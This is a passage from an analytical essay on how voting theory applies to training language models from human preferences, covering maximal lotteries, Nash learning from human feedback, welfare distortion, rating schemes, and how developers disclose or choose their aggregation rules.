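Brandl and Brandt's result strongly challenges Mishra's claim that no unique rule treats every reinforcer equally. If we allow lotteries and drop transitivity, Arrow's own conditions can lead to a single rule that treats everyone equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues go further and describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that avoids Arrow's impossibility result. That description omits the assumption about how people compare lotteries, which is the easiest part of the argument to reject. Someone who rejects it, or who objects to random answers, still has to choose among Borda, Kemeny and the other rules.

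### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can't list every possible answer to a prompt and solve the game directly, so *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to whole language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is then to find a language model whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other language model. If both players choose such a model, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching to another model.

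The probability of winning is one half plus half the margin, expressed as a share of the reinforcers, so maximising the margin also maximises the probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people pick at random. Halpern and colleagues add that the solution and the maximal lottery coincide only for a fixed prompt with finitely many outputs and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

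Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent a cycle. It is also less sensitive to how often the developer samples each output, because it estimates the result of each contest separately. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the sampling rates don't matter. With limited data, its estimates for rarely compared outputs can still be poor.

#### Training against an opponent

At each step of training, the language model writes one answer to a prompt and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates which answer people would prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that it wins more often.

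The simplest approach is self-play, where the model's opponent is its current version. In a game with cycles, self-play can keep circling the solution without reaching it, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to whatever beats the last move. The average of all past versions may converge, but storing and running many large models takes a lot of memory and compute.

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. They prove that the latest version of an idealised model, which can set each output's probability freely, converges to the equilibrium of the game with a drift penalty. Its distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

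They tested several opponents on a summarisation task and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judge the results.

| Opponent during training | Share of comparisons won against standard RLHF |
| --- | --- |
| The current model (self-play) | 48.9% |
| A blend with 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% |
| A blend with 50% weight on the starting model | 50.1% |
| A blend with 75% weight on the starting model | 28.4% |
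| The starting model only | 14.8% |

The model trained with the 12.5% blend also beat every other model in the comparison. But Munos and colleagues say they aimed to show how the method can work in practice, not to prove it superior, since the quality of the preference and reward models also affects the results. The test also provides little evidence about voting, because a single AI judge compared the summaries, rather than people with conflicting values.

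#### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to the voting problem. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, for its favourite colour, and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated populations. They trained one copy with a reward model and standard RLHF, and another with a self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery.

| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
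| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | One colour, always (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows confirm that standard RLHF, like the Borda count, can reverse its choice when green is added. In the third row, all three colours should get equal scores, so RLHF chose green because of chance differences in training.

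These results show that training can find the maximal lottery in simple cases, but the task was much easier than ordinary training. There were only three possible answers, each a single word, and the self-play method used the actual win rates from the data. In ordinary training, a learned preference model would have to estimate win rates for answers that nobody had compared.

### When does the solution mix outputs?

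Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash learning solution puts all its probability on one output exactly when that output is a Condorcet winner. In that case, the solution is unique.

A Condorcet winner beats, on average, any lottery that sometimes gives another output. If there is no Condorcet winner, every output loses to some other one, so an opponent can beat any model that always gives the same answer. A mixture of two outputs also loses, to whichever of the two beats the other. So a mixed solution always contains at least three outputs.

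Liu and colleagues also show that the solution only uses outputs from the Smith set, the smallest set whose members each beat every output outside it. The solution may not use every output in the set. In one of their examples, four outputs form a cycle, and the solution gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero.

They present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, and argue that it will usually happen because Condorcet winners become rare as the number of outputs grows. That argument relies on their model of random rankings. If real preferences about outputs are more like voters' preferences about parties, where a Condorcet winner almost always exists, Nash learning will mostly produce one answer.

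#### A bare majority can take everything

With two outputs and a 51 to 49 split, the maximal lottery always selects the majority's choice, whereas a random dictatorship would select the minority's choice 49% of the time. So a maximal lottery protects a minority only when majorities conflict with each other.

Munos and colleagues argue that their Nash solution responds more smoothly than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example, the first type of person prefers y2 to y1, the second prefers y1 to y3, and the third prefers y3 to y2, and each is otherwise indifferent. If the three types make up 31%, 34.5% and 34.5% of the population, RLHF without a drift penalty always gives y1. If the shares are 36%, 32% and 32%, it always gives y2. Between the two cases, the Nash solution's probabilities of giving y1, y2 and y3 change only from 34.5%, 34.5% and 31% to 32%, 32% and 36%.

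The solution is smooth while a cycle lasts but can jump when the cycle breaks. In Mishra's example, suppose that some of the 45 reinforcers who rank s1 last switch, one at a time, to the ranking s1, s2, s3. As the number who rank s1 first rises from 30 to 49, the probability of s1 stays at exactly 50%. When the number reaches 51, the probability is 100%.

### Different answers for different users

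If a developer used the maximal lottery in Mishra's example, 50% of users would get s1, 40% would get s2 and 10% would get s3, whatever their own views. Those who got s3 would see an answer to which 75 of the 100 reinforcers preferred s2. Users could also keep asking until they got the answer they wanted.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example where random choice seems harmless. Many summaries of the French Revolution might be about equally good, and a model could give any of those in the Smith set. Brandl and Brandt also apply their theorem to budgets, where the probabilities become shares of spending. A model that answers a prompt many times divides its answers in a similar way. Random choice is harder to defend for a contested moral question, because each user typically sees one answer and may take it as the model's considered view. If the developer knew which bloc each user belonged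 to, it could give every user their first choice without a lottery.

### Near-copies

Maximal lotteries handle copies better than the Borda count. If s1 and s2 are the only outputs and s1 beats s2 head to head, adding a slightly worse copy of s2 can change the Borda winner but not the maximal lottery, because s1 still beats both versions. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves a general result for a version of the method that allows for uncertain margins. An optimal lottery remains optimal after a copy is added if the copy does no better than the original against any opponent.

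Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate copy of an output can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose s1 beats s2 by 51 to 49 and so has a probability of 100%. If a rewording of s2 beats s1 by 51 to 49, and most people prefer it to the original s2, the rewording gets all the probability and s1 gets none. The change may be justified if people like the new wording better, but a developer who samples many paraphrases of one answer gives that answer more chances to win the few extra votes it needs.

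### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

In practice, developers using Nash learning penalise the model for drifting from the starting model, as they do in RLHF. The penalised game always has a unique equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

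If there are only two outputs and 55% prefer s1, training multiplies the ratio of s1's probability to s2's by e^(0.05/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose τ is 0.05. If the starting model gives each output half the time, the trained model gives s1 about 73% of the time. If the starting model gives s1 only 10% of the time, the trained model gives it about 23% of the time, so most users still get the output that the majority rejects.

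The penalty therefore softens the objection that a bare majority takes everything, but it does so by giving weight to the starting model's habits, which no reinforcer voted for. It also weakens the guarantee that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability, which Liu and colleagues prove only for a penalty that shrinks to zero. (Halpern and colleagues report that a separate guarantee about people's overall welfare does survive the penalty.)

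*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalised maximal lottery to compare AI agents and shows that errors in the estimated margins can affect the equilibrium more when the penalty is weak. A developer who wants the true maximal lottery therefore needs precise estimates of close contests.

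## Would asking how strongly people prefer an output avoid the theorem?

A ranking shows that a reinforcer prefers s1 to s2, but not by how much. Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that work from rankings, so it does not settle what a developer could do with ratings. Arrow deliberately excluded strength of preference. In economics, utility is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

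### Grades

Suppose each reinforcer grades every output as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the developer ranks the outputs by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, with an odd number of people, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. The order of two outputs depends only on the grades for those two, and medians can't form a cycle. Arrow came to accept this, saying in a 2012 interview that grading "changes the nature of voting".

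The rule works only if people mean the same thing by each grade. In the table below, the three blocs keep their rankings from the 30/45/25 example, and only the generosity of their grading changes.

| | If the 30 are generous | If the 25 are generous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 reinforcers | s1 excellent, s2 good, s3 poor | s1 good, s2 acceptable, s3 poor |
| 45 reinforcers | s2 good, s3 acceptable, s1 poor | s2 good, s3 acceptable, s1 poor |
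| 25 reinforcers | s3 good, s1 acceptable, s2 poor | s3 excellent, s1 good, s2 poor |
| Median for s1 | Acceptable | Good |
| Median for s2 | Good | Acceptable |
| Median for s3 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The winner changes from s2 to s1. This makes sense if the 25 really do like their second choice more in the right-hand column, but not if they are just lenient graders, and the grades look the same either way. Balinski and Laraki, who developed a refined version of median grading, insist that people must have a common language of grades. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

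### Numbers without a common unit

Numerical ratings seem to contain more information than grades, but they have the same weakness. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds if people report how strongly they prefer each output, as long as we can't compare one person's numbers with another's. Suppose Ann and Ben value two outputs as follows:

| | s1 | s2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | 4 |
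| Ben | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |
| Ben's values multiplied by 3 | 6 | 15 |
| New total | 16 | 19 |

If Ben's and Ann's numbers have no common unit, tripling Ben's is like converting metres to feet. This doesn't change what Ben wants, but it reverses the order of the totals. A rule that ignores arbitrary units therefore can't simply add the numbers.

*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof that changing the formula does not avoid the theorem. By IIA, the order of s1 and s2 can depend only on people's numbers for those two outputs. Dividing Ann's numbers, 10 and 4, by 6 and adding 98⅓ turns them into 100 and 99. Similar rescaling can turn them into any other two numbers, provided the first stays larger. If the result must stay the same under every such change, it can depend only on which of Ann's numbers is larger. The same holds for Ben,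 so the rule depends only on rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

A developer could create a common unit by rescaling everyone's numbers so that their best output gets 1 and their worst gets 0. This is the same as a majority vote when there are two outputs, but it breaks IIA when there are three. Suppose Ann values s3 at 0 and Ben values it at 1. After rescaling, s2 beats s1 by 1.40 to 1.25. If Ann's value for s3 rises to 3, s1 wins by 1.25 to 1.14, although neither person has changed their mind about s1 or s2.

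### What a common unit makes possible

If one point means the same for every rater, the developer can add up the scores and train the model towards the output with the highest total. Ranking outputs by their totals always gives a transitive order, and it satisfies Pareto and IIA without a dictator.

In the 30/45/25 example, suppose everyone values their first choice at 10, their second at 5 and their last at 0. The totals are 425 for s1, 600 for s2 and 475 for s3, which is the Borda order. Borda in effect assumes that each step down a ranking lowers an output's value by the same amount for everyone. If the 30 care three times as much as everyone else, s1 wins instead, with 1,025 to s2's 900. Majorities still form a cycle in both cases, but the cycle doesn't affect the result.

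John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding utilities in 1955, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use to justify training towards a weighted sum. It has two premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and so does the group.
2. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

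The second premise implies that the group's value for a lottery depends only on the list of individual utilities it produces. The first implies that the value of an even chance of two such lists must be the average of their values. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities (plus a constant) has this property.

The argument doesn't determine the weights. If we triple Ben's numbers and divide Ben's weight by three, the group's ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Sen also objected that numbers representing choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are.

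Comparing how much an output matters to different people seems more plausible for some prompts than for others. Few would deny that someone who could be injured by a wrong drug dose has more at stake than someone who finds the answer's tone a little cold, and Sen argued that using comparable information about welfare in such judgments can be justifiable. But when two people disagree about what a chatbot should tell users about abortion, it is hard to know what would show that one cares twice as much as the other.

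### Why comparison labels hide average welfare

Most preference data consists of comparisons, so even a developer who accepts a common unit for strength of preference has to infer how much people value each output from their picks. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is impossible in general, even with two outputs and unlimited data.

Suppose each person's picks follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in how much they value the two outputs in place of the gap in scores. Here are two populations:

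| | How much more they value y than y′ | How often they pick y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First population: everyone | 0.41 | 60% |
| Second population: 90% of people | 0.69 | 66.7% |
| Second population: the other 10% | −10 | Almost never |

In both populations, y wins 60% of the comparisons. On average, people in the first value y more by 0.41, while people in the second value y′ more by 0.38 because a small group strongly prefers it. The labels look the same, so any training method that uses only them must treat the two populations alike.

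This group's strength of feeling barely affects the win rate because the formula levels off as the gap in value grows. A person who values y′ more by 3 already picks it 95% of the time, so a gap of 10 raises that rate by less than 5 percentage points. If a developer could ask one person about the same pair many times, and each answer was independent, the share of picks would reveal the size of that person's gap. With one answer each from many people, the developer sees only the average pick rate across the group.

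### How much welfare can a rule lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare a training method can lose. It assumes that each person values each output between 0 and 1, and defines welfare as the average value. A method's distortion is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the method obtains, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that, for the worst population, the method obtains half the welfare that was achievable.

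The results depend on a number η, which measures how reliably people pick the output they value more. The probability of picking y is now 1 / (1 + e^(−η × gap)), where the gap is the value of y minus the value of the other output. If η is near 0, people choose almost at random. If it is very large, they nearly always pick the output they prefer, even when the gap is small.

When each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

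(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is about η/2 when η is large. Nash learning, which trains a model to win at least half the time against any rival, achieves exactly this bound. Bradley–Terry training without a drift penalty does worse. Its distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most the square of the expression above, which is of order η².

| η | Chance of picking an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
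| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| About 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable. People make more mistakes when they care less about a choice, so how often they make mistakes is evidence of how strongly they prefer one output. If nobody ever made a mistake, their picks would provide no evidence of preference strength.

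The proof of the lower bound uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal its best output. Suppose η is about 4.6, and 19% of people value one output at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81% value that output at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority picks its favourite 99% of the time, while the majority picks against it only 61% of the time, so every comparison splits evenly. The favourite has an average value of 0.19, and each of the others has 0.08. When there are many outputs, any rule will usually pick one of the others, whose average value is lower by a factor of about 2.3.

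The proof for Nash learning uses the same flattening. At this η, increasing the gap in value between two outputs from 0 to 0.1 raises someone's chance of picking the one they value more by 11.5 percentage points. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, each 0.1 adds an average of only 4.9 points. Comparisons can therefore overweight small preferences relative to large ones by a factor of at most 11.5/4.9, or 2.34. Because the Nash solution at least ties with the welfare-maximising output, its welfare can be lower by at most that factor.

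If each person supplies several comparisons, a rule might do better by using how that person's answers relate to each other. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound still applies to any rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to an output that loses to every other output. Nash learning and Borda both meet this condition.

#### When the model must stay near its starting point

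When training limits drift from the starting model, Nash learning keeps its bound, but the distortion of Bradley–Terry training can grow exponentially with η. Suppose η is 10 and nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 0.02% of people value only b. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of that 0.02%. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, b gets a higher score than a. If the starting model also almost never produces c, the limit on drift means training can do little except choose between a and b. It picks b, whose average value is about 1/500 of a's.

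This example is contrived, because c has to appear in the data tens of thousands of times as often as a or b, yet hardly ever in the starting model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

#### A test with coffee

Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. It simulated one comparison per person, always consistent with that person's ratings. It then used other people's ratings to measure the welfare of overlapping groups, such as those defined by age or coffee expertise.

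For the worst-served group, the average distortion of Nash learning was 1.28, so the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more value. Serving each coffee equally often did better, at 1.12. Nash learning raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. The researchers' own method, which learns a different mix for each combination of groups, reached 1.08.

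The theory guarantees nothing when people pick without mistakes (an infinite η), so these low figures are encouraging. But every mix had to stay fairly close to an even one, which also keeps the ratios low. The measurements also assume that one person's rating of a coffee is comparable with another's, so they can't test that assumption.

### Asking better questions

If one comparison per person reveals too little, the developer can ask each person to make the same comparison twice. Suppose half of all picks favour y. Everyone may be indifferent, or two equal camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. If each person's two answers are independent, indifferent people will repeat their first answer half the time. People in the two camps will repeat theirs about 98% of the time if they pick their preferred output 99% of the time.

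Halpern and colleagues report proofs by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues for people whose values depend linearly on known features of the outputs. If each person makes only one comparison, a developer can't tell from the data which of two outputs is better under a more egalitarian objective. If each person makes two, then under mild further conditions the developer can work out how many people hold each set of values and maximise any measure of welfare.

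Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three outputs. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that this gives essentially complete information under suitable conditions. Response times can also help, since someone who takes longer to choose may care less about the difference.

These methods still need assumptions to compare people. Gölz and colleagues assume that η is the same for everyone. If Ann answers carefully and Ben answers in a hurry, Ben's extra mistakes will look like weaker preferences. Response times have a similar problem because some people read faster than others. A developer could estimate how careful each person is from questions with known answers, but would still have to assume that people are equally careful on questions of value.

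### Exaggeration

Direct ratings avoid this guesswork, but a developer who adds them up gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ann values s1 at 6 and s2 at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Reporting 10 and 0 instead gives her ten times as much influence, and she doesn't need to know how anyone else will vote. If everyone does this, adding up the ratings gives the same result as a majority vote.

Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which output each person prefers in each comparison and ignoring the reported strength, which is the information that made ratings attractive. Paid raters with no stake in the model may have little reason to exaggerate, but people rating answers about their own religion or government might do so.

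### Which kind of welfare?

Even if everyone reports honestly on a common scale, the developer still has to decide what to maximise. The total is one option. Another is Nash welfare, the product of people's values, which favours more equal outcomes and is unrelated to Nash learning. A third is the value to the worst-off person. Each picks a different output here:

| | Ann's value | Ben's value | Total | Product | Worst-off |
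| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| s2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| s3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

All three measures treat Ann and Ben equally. They differ in how large a gain to Ben justifies a loss to Ann, and we can't determine that from either person's ratings.

As with voting rules, conditions can narrow the choice of how to combine people's values. For three or more people with fully comparable values, Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem that leaves essentially two options, the total and leximin. Leximin helps the worst-off person first and uses the next worst-off to break ties. The theorem's conditions include equal treatment, a strong form of Pareto, and no influence for people unaffected by a choice. Only the total remains if small changes in people's values must never cause large changes in the ranking. Leximin is the only option left if we can compare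 how well off people are but not the sizes of their gains.

Nash welfare isn't on the list because it depends on where the scale starts. If we add 10 to every value in the table, the products become 220, 208 and 196, and s1 overtakes s2. But Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, because tripling Ben's values triples every product. So a developer who can identify a meaningful zero for each person, such as getting no answer, could use it without deciding whose points are worth more.

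Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a compromise that maximises the total while limiting how badly any person or group can do. In the table, this compromise picks s1 if there is no limit, s2 if nobody may fall below 2, and s3 if nobody may fall below 4.

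## Who chooses the rule, and do developers disclose it?

Mishra's main worry about governance is that each developer chooses its voting rule in private. Two developers could hire reinforcers with the same preferences and still train models that behave differently, which makes it hard for an outsider to audit either model.

In the colour example, a reward model fitted to every vote favours red, while one fitted to majority labels favours blue. A developer could truthfully describe either as a Bradley–Terry model fitted to human comparisons.

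Mishra proposes that developers state the voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer trained it. The card would also have to cover how the developer sampled the outputs, how many people judged each pair, and what the developer did with minority judgments, because these can affect the winner too.

Mishra thinks the simplest solution is for all developers to adopt the same rule, although it is "not obvious" how they could agree on one.

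### Voting on the voting rule

Suppose the 100 reinforcers in the 30/45/25 example vote on three rules, and each judges a rule only by the output it would select.

| Rule | Output it selects |
| --- | --- |
| Instant runoff | s1 |
| Borda count | s2 |
| Two-stage vote: s1 against s2, then the winner against s3 | s3 |

Their preferences among the rules then form the same cycle as their preferences among the outputs. Instant runoff beats Borda by 55 to 45, Borda beats the two-stage vote by 75 to 25, and the two-stage vote beats instant runoff by 70 to 30. They need another rule to choose among the three, and whichever of the three they use for this will win. If they use instant runoff, the two-stage vote is eliminated because it has only 25 first choices, and instant runoff then beats Borda by 55 to 45. If they use Borda, it wins with 120 points, more than either rival. If they use the two-stage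 vote, it enters last and beats instant runoff by 70 to 30.

This regress can end if everyone accepts a condition such as neutrality. Neutrality excludes the two-stage vote, which favours whichever option enters last. That leaves instant runoff and the Borda count, and instant runoff wins by 55 to 45 even when the Borda count is used to choose between them.

The regress is also weaker in practice because a developer applies one rule to many prompts. Reinforcers can't easily predict which rule will favour them, so they have more reason to judge the rules by general properties, though they may still disagree about those properties. Developers could then adopt a common rule as a convention, much as countries choose which side of the road to drive on. That would make their models easier to compare, but it wouldn't show that the rule was best.

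### What developers disclose

Mishra noted in 2023 that OpenAI did not report voting rules in its system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 briefly describes how Anthropic hires people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and its standards for their pay and wellbeing. The passage does not explain how many people judge each comparison or how Anthropic resolves their disagreements, and the card's detailed table of contents lists no section on the subject. An auditor could not identify the voting rule from that passage, though one card is weak evidence about the industry.

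Both companies have published more about experiments in which they asked the public how a model should behave.

#### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a model compares outputs using a written list of principles, called a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and to vote on each other's proposals. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

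The researchers counted the votes as follows:

1. An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
2. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with it, and multiplied the two shares.
3. They took the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

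If both groups like a statement equally, about 85% of each must agree with it. If everyone in one group agrees, 72.3% of the other is enough. The groups had 708 and 386 members, so a statement could pass with less overall support than one that failed:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Product | Overall support | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement A | 84% | 84% | 0.706 | 84% | Fails |
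| Statement B | 73% | 100% | 0.730 | 82.5% | Passes |

The two groups have equal weight, so one person in the smaller group has nearly twice the influence of one in the larger group. The rule is still anonymous in the formal sense, because people's votes determine their group. If two people swapped ballots, they would also swap groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", because the larger group could not impose a principle that most of the smaller group rejected. But the method protects only the groups that the algorithm identifies, so a minority of 10% whose members are spread across both groups could lose on every statement. The agreement required also rises with the number of groups. If four groups agreed with a statement at equal rates, each rate would have to be about 92% for the product to reach 0.723.

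Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off. They could have kept every statement and given the more popular ones more weight in training. They merged similar statements by hand so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because several people had submitted it.

The vote did not settle how to resolve conflicts between principles, and the researchers left those trade-offs to the model. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public's constitution matched US survey opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers attribute this to the model declining to give an opinion more often. So people can choose a model's principles and still not get the answers they would give themselves.

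#### OpenAI's surveys

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI decided which to adopt in an internal review.

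OpenAI gives no formula for combining the rankings of different participants, and it leaves the question of how to handle disagreement among them to future research. In one of its methods, an AI model kept the proposed changes that raised agreement with the crowd. If OpenAI measured agreement separately for each person and each pair of responses, this method pushes the Model Spec towards Kemeny's ranking, which contradicts the fewest individual preferences. But OpenAI does not say how it measured agreement, and an internal review made the final decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such surveys as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI behaviour, which seems too strong when the public only advises.

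*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI research dataset drawn from the same participants, is more explicit about its counting method. In a follow-up test, people ranked three responses to a prompt, and the researchers averaged each response's position to get the crowd's ranking. This is equivalent to the Borda count, since the average position equals 3 minus the average Borda score. In the 30/45/25 example, the average positions are 1.80 for s2, 2.05 for s3 and 2.15 for s1.

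The participants also rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. In the fuller version of the dataset, a response earns points for each criterion it meets. The points equal the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater. This method assumes that one person's 8 means the same as another's.

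A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to keep to economics, and others wanted it to discuss gender equality. The shorter version includes gender equality and omits the request to keep to economics. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects participants' dominant views, and that other ways of counting would produce different scores. They released the raw ratings partly so that others could try those methods. None of this shows how OpenAI combines judgments when it trains the models it sells.

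### Choosing a rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues recommend making the vote an explicit step in training. A panel of people would rank the same outputs, a voting rule would merge their rankings into one, and the reward model would learn from the merged ranking. This ranking contains no conflicts, so a Bradley–Terry fit can reproduce it if each output has its own score. The developer could then use any rule, including instant runoff, which needs more information than pooled comparisons provide. The disadvantage is that several people have to rank every set of outputs.

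In a cheaper variant, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an output, then simulates the ratings of a representative sample of the population and combines them. The developer could hold a simulated vote each time a user asks a question, or use a rule to pick three answers and present them as a list. But the ballots are only predictions, and they may be least accurate for small groups.

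Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers first decide which conditions matter for their purpose, and they don't recommend a single rule. They think resistance to near-copies probably matters for chatbots, and note that Borda does badly on it. They leave open whether anonymity is right for training, since some evaluators are more experienced than others.

#### Building the rule into the loss

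An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the usual comparisons but change the loss. Suppose a reinforcer prefers y to y′, and let the gap be y's score minus that of y′. Their Soft Kemeny loss for this judgment is

1 / (1 + e^(gap/τ))

where τ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

| Gap | Bradley–Terry loss | Soft Kemeny, τ = 1 | Soft Kemeny, τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
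| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 0 when the scores agree with the reinforcer and 1 when they don't. The total loss then counts contradicted preferences, the number that Kemeny's rule minimises. In the colour example, the order blue, red, green contradicts four individual preferences, while red, blue, green contradicts five. Changing the loss moves blue to first place with the same data.

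The Soft Kemeny loss is harder to minimise than the Bradley–Terry loss. At a gap of −10 with τ = 1, a small increase in y's score reduces the Bradley–Terry loss more than 20,000 times as fast as it reduces the Soft Kemeny loss. Training that starts with a pair badly out of order may never correct the order.

An and colleagues also propose a Soft Copeland loss, which rewards the correct order of a pair up to a limit and slightly penalises large gaps. They prove that it follows the majority when there is only one pair. With several pairs, it does not match the Copeland rule, which ignores the size of each majority, because a 75 to 25 majority counts five times as much as a 55 to 45 majority under this loss. If the penalty is very small, minimising the loss gives Kemeny's ranking, which puts s2 first in the 30/45/25 example, although the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie. A developer who wants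 the Copeland rule can get it more simply by fitting the usual loss to majority labels.

The researchers tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options. When they mixed populations with different preferences, Bradley–Terry often failed to choose the Condorcet winner, while Soft Kemeny always chose it and came closest to Kemeny's ranking. Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable. This is consistent with the analysis above, because Kemeny and Copeland both choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. Each option had its own score, and the researchers did not train a language model, so it is unclear how well either loss would work at scale.

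### Several models for several groups

Mishra's other policy proposal is to build a family of models for particular groups or tasks instead of looking for one model that suits everyone. In the 30/45/25 example, three models would give every bloc its first choice. With two models, one giving s2 to the 45 and the other giving s1 to everyone else, 75 people would get their first choice and the other 25 their second.

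Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who split up instead of forcing a minority to eat at a restaurant they dislike. A developer could form the groups in advance, for example by country, or collect feedback first and then group people who gave similar answers.

They also describe the drawbacks of separate models, which may divide people unnecessarily. Some institutions, such as a government that serves all its citizens, need a single system. Models with different goals may also have to interact, which could lead to conflict.

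Another difficulty is that some answers affect people outside the group. A group's preference about tone is largely its own business, but instructions for making a weapon could harm others. Someone still has to decide which questions each group may settle for itself, and that decision applies to everyone.

### Reinforcers who misreport

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule that accepts every combination of voters' rankings and picks one winner from at least three possible outputs is strategyproof only if it always picks the same person's first choice. Riker drew on this result, known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

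One proof uses Arrow's theorem. It starts with a strategyproof rule and uses it to build a collective ranking. For each pair of outputs, we move both to the top of everyone's ballot, keeping each voter's order between the two, and rank the winner higher. The resulting ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

In the earlier example of dishonest voting under Borda, 45 people had to misreport together, but sometimes one person is enough. Suppose Ann ranks four outputs a, b, c, d, while Ben and Cara both rank them c, b, d, a. Output c wins with 7 points to b's 6. If Ann instead reports b, a, d, c, then b, which she prefers to c, wins by 7 points to 6.

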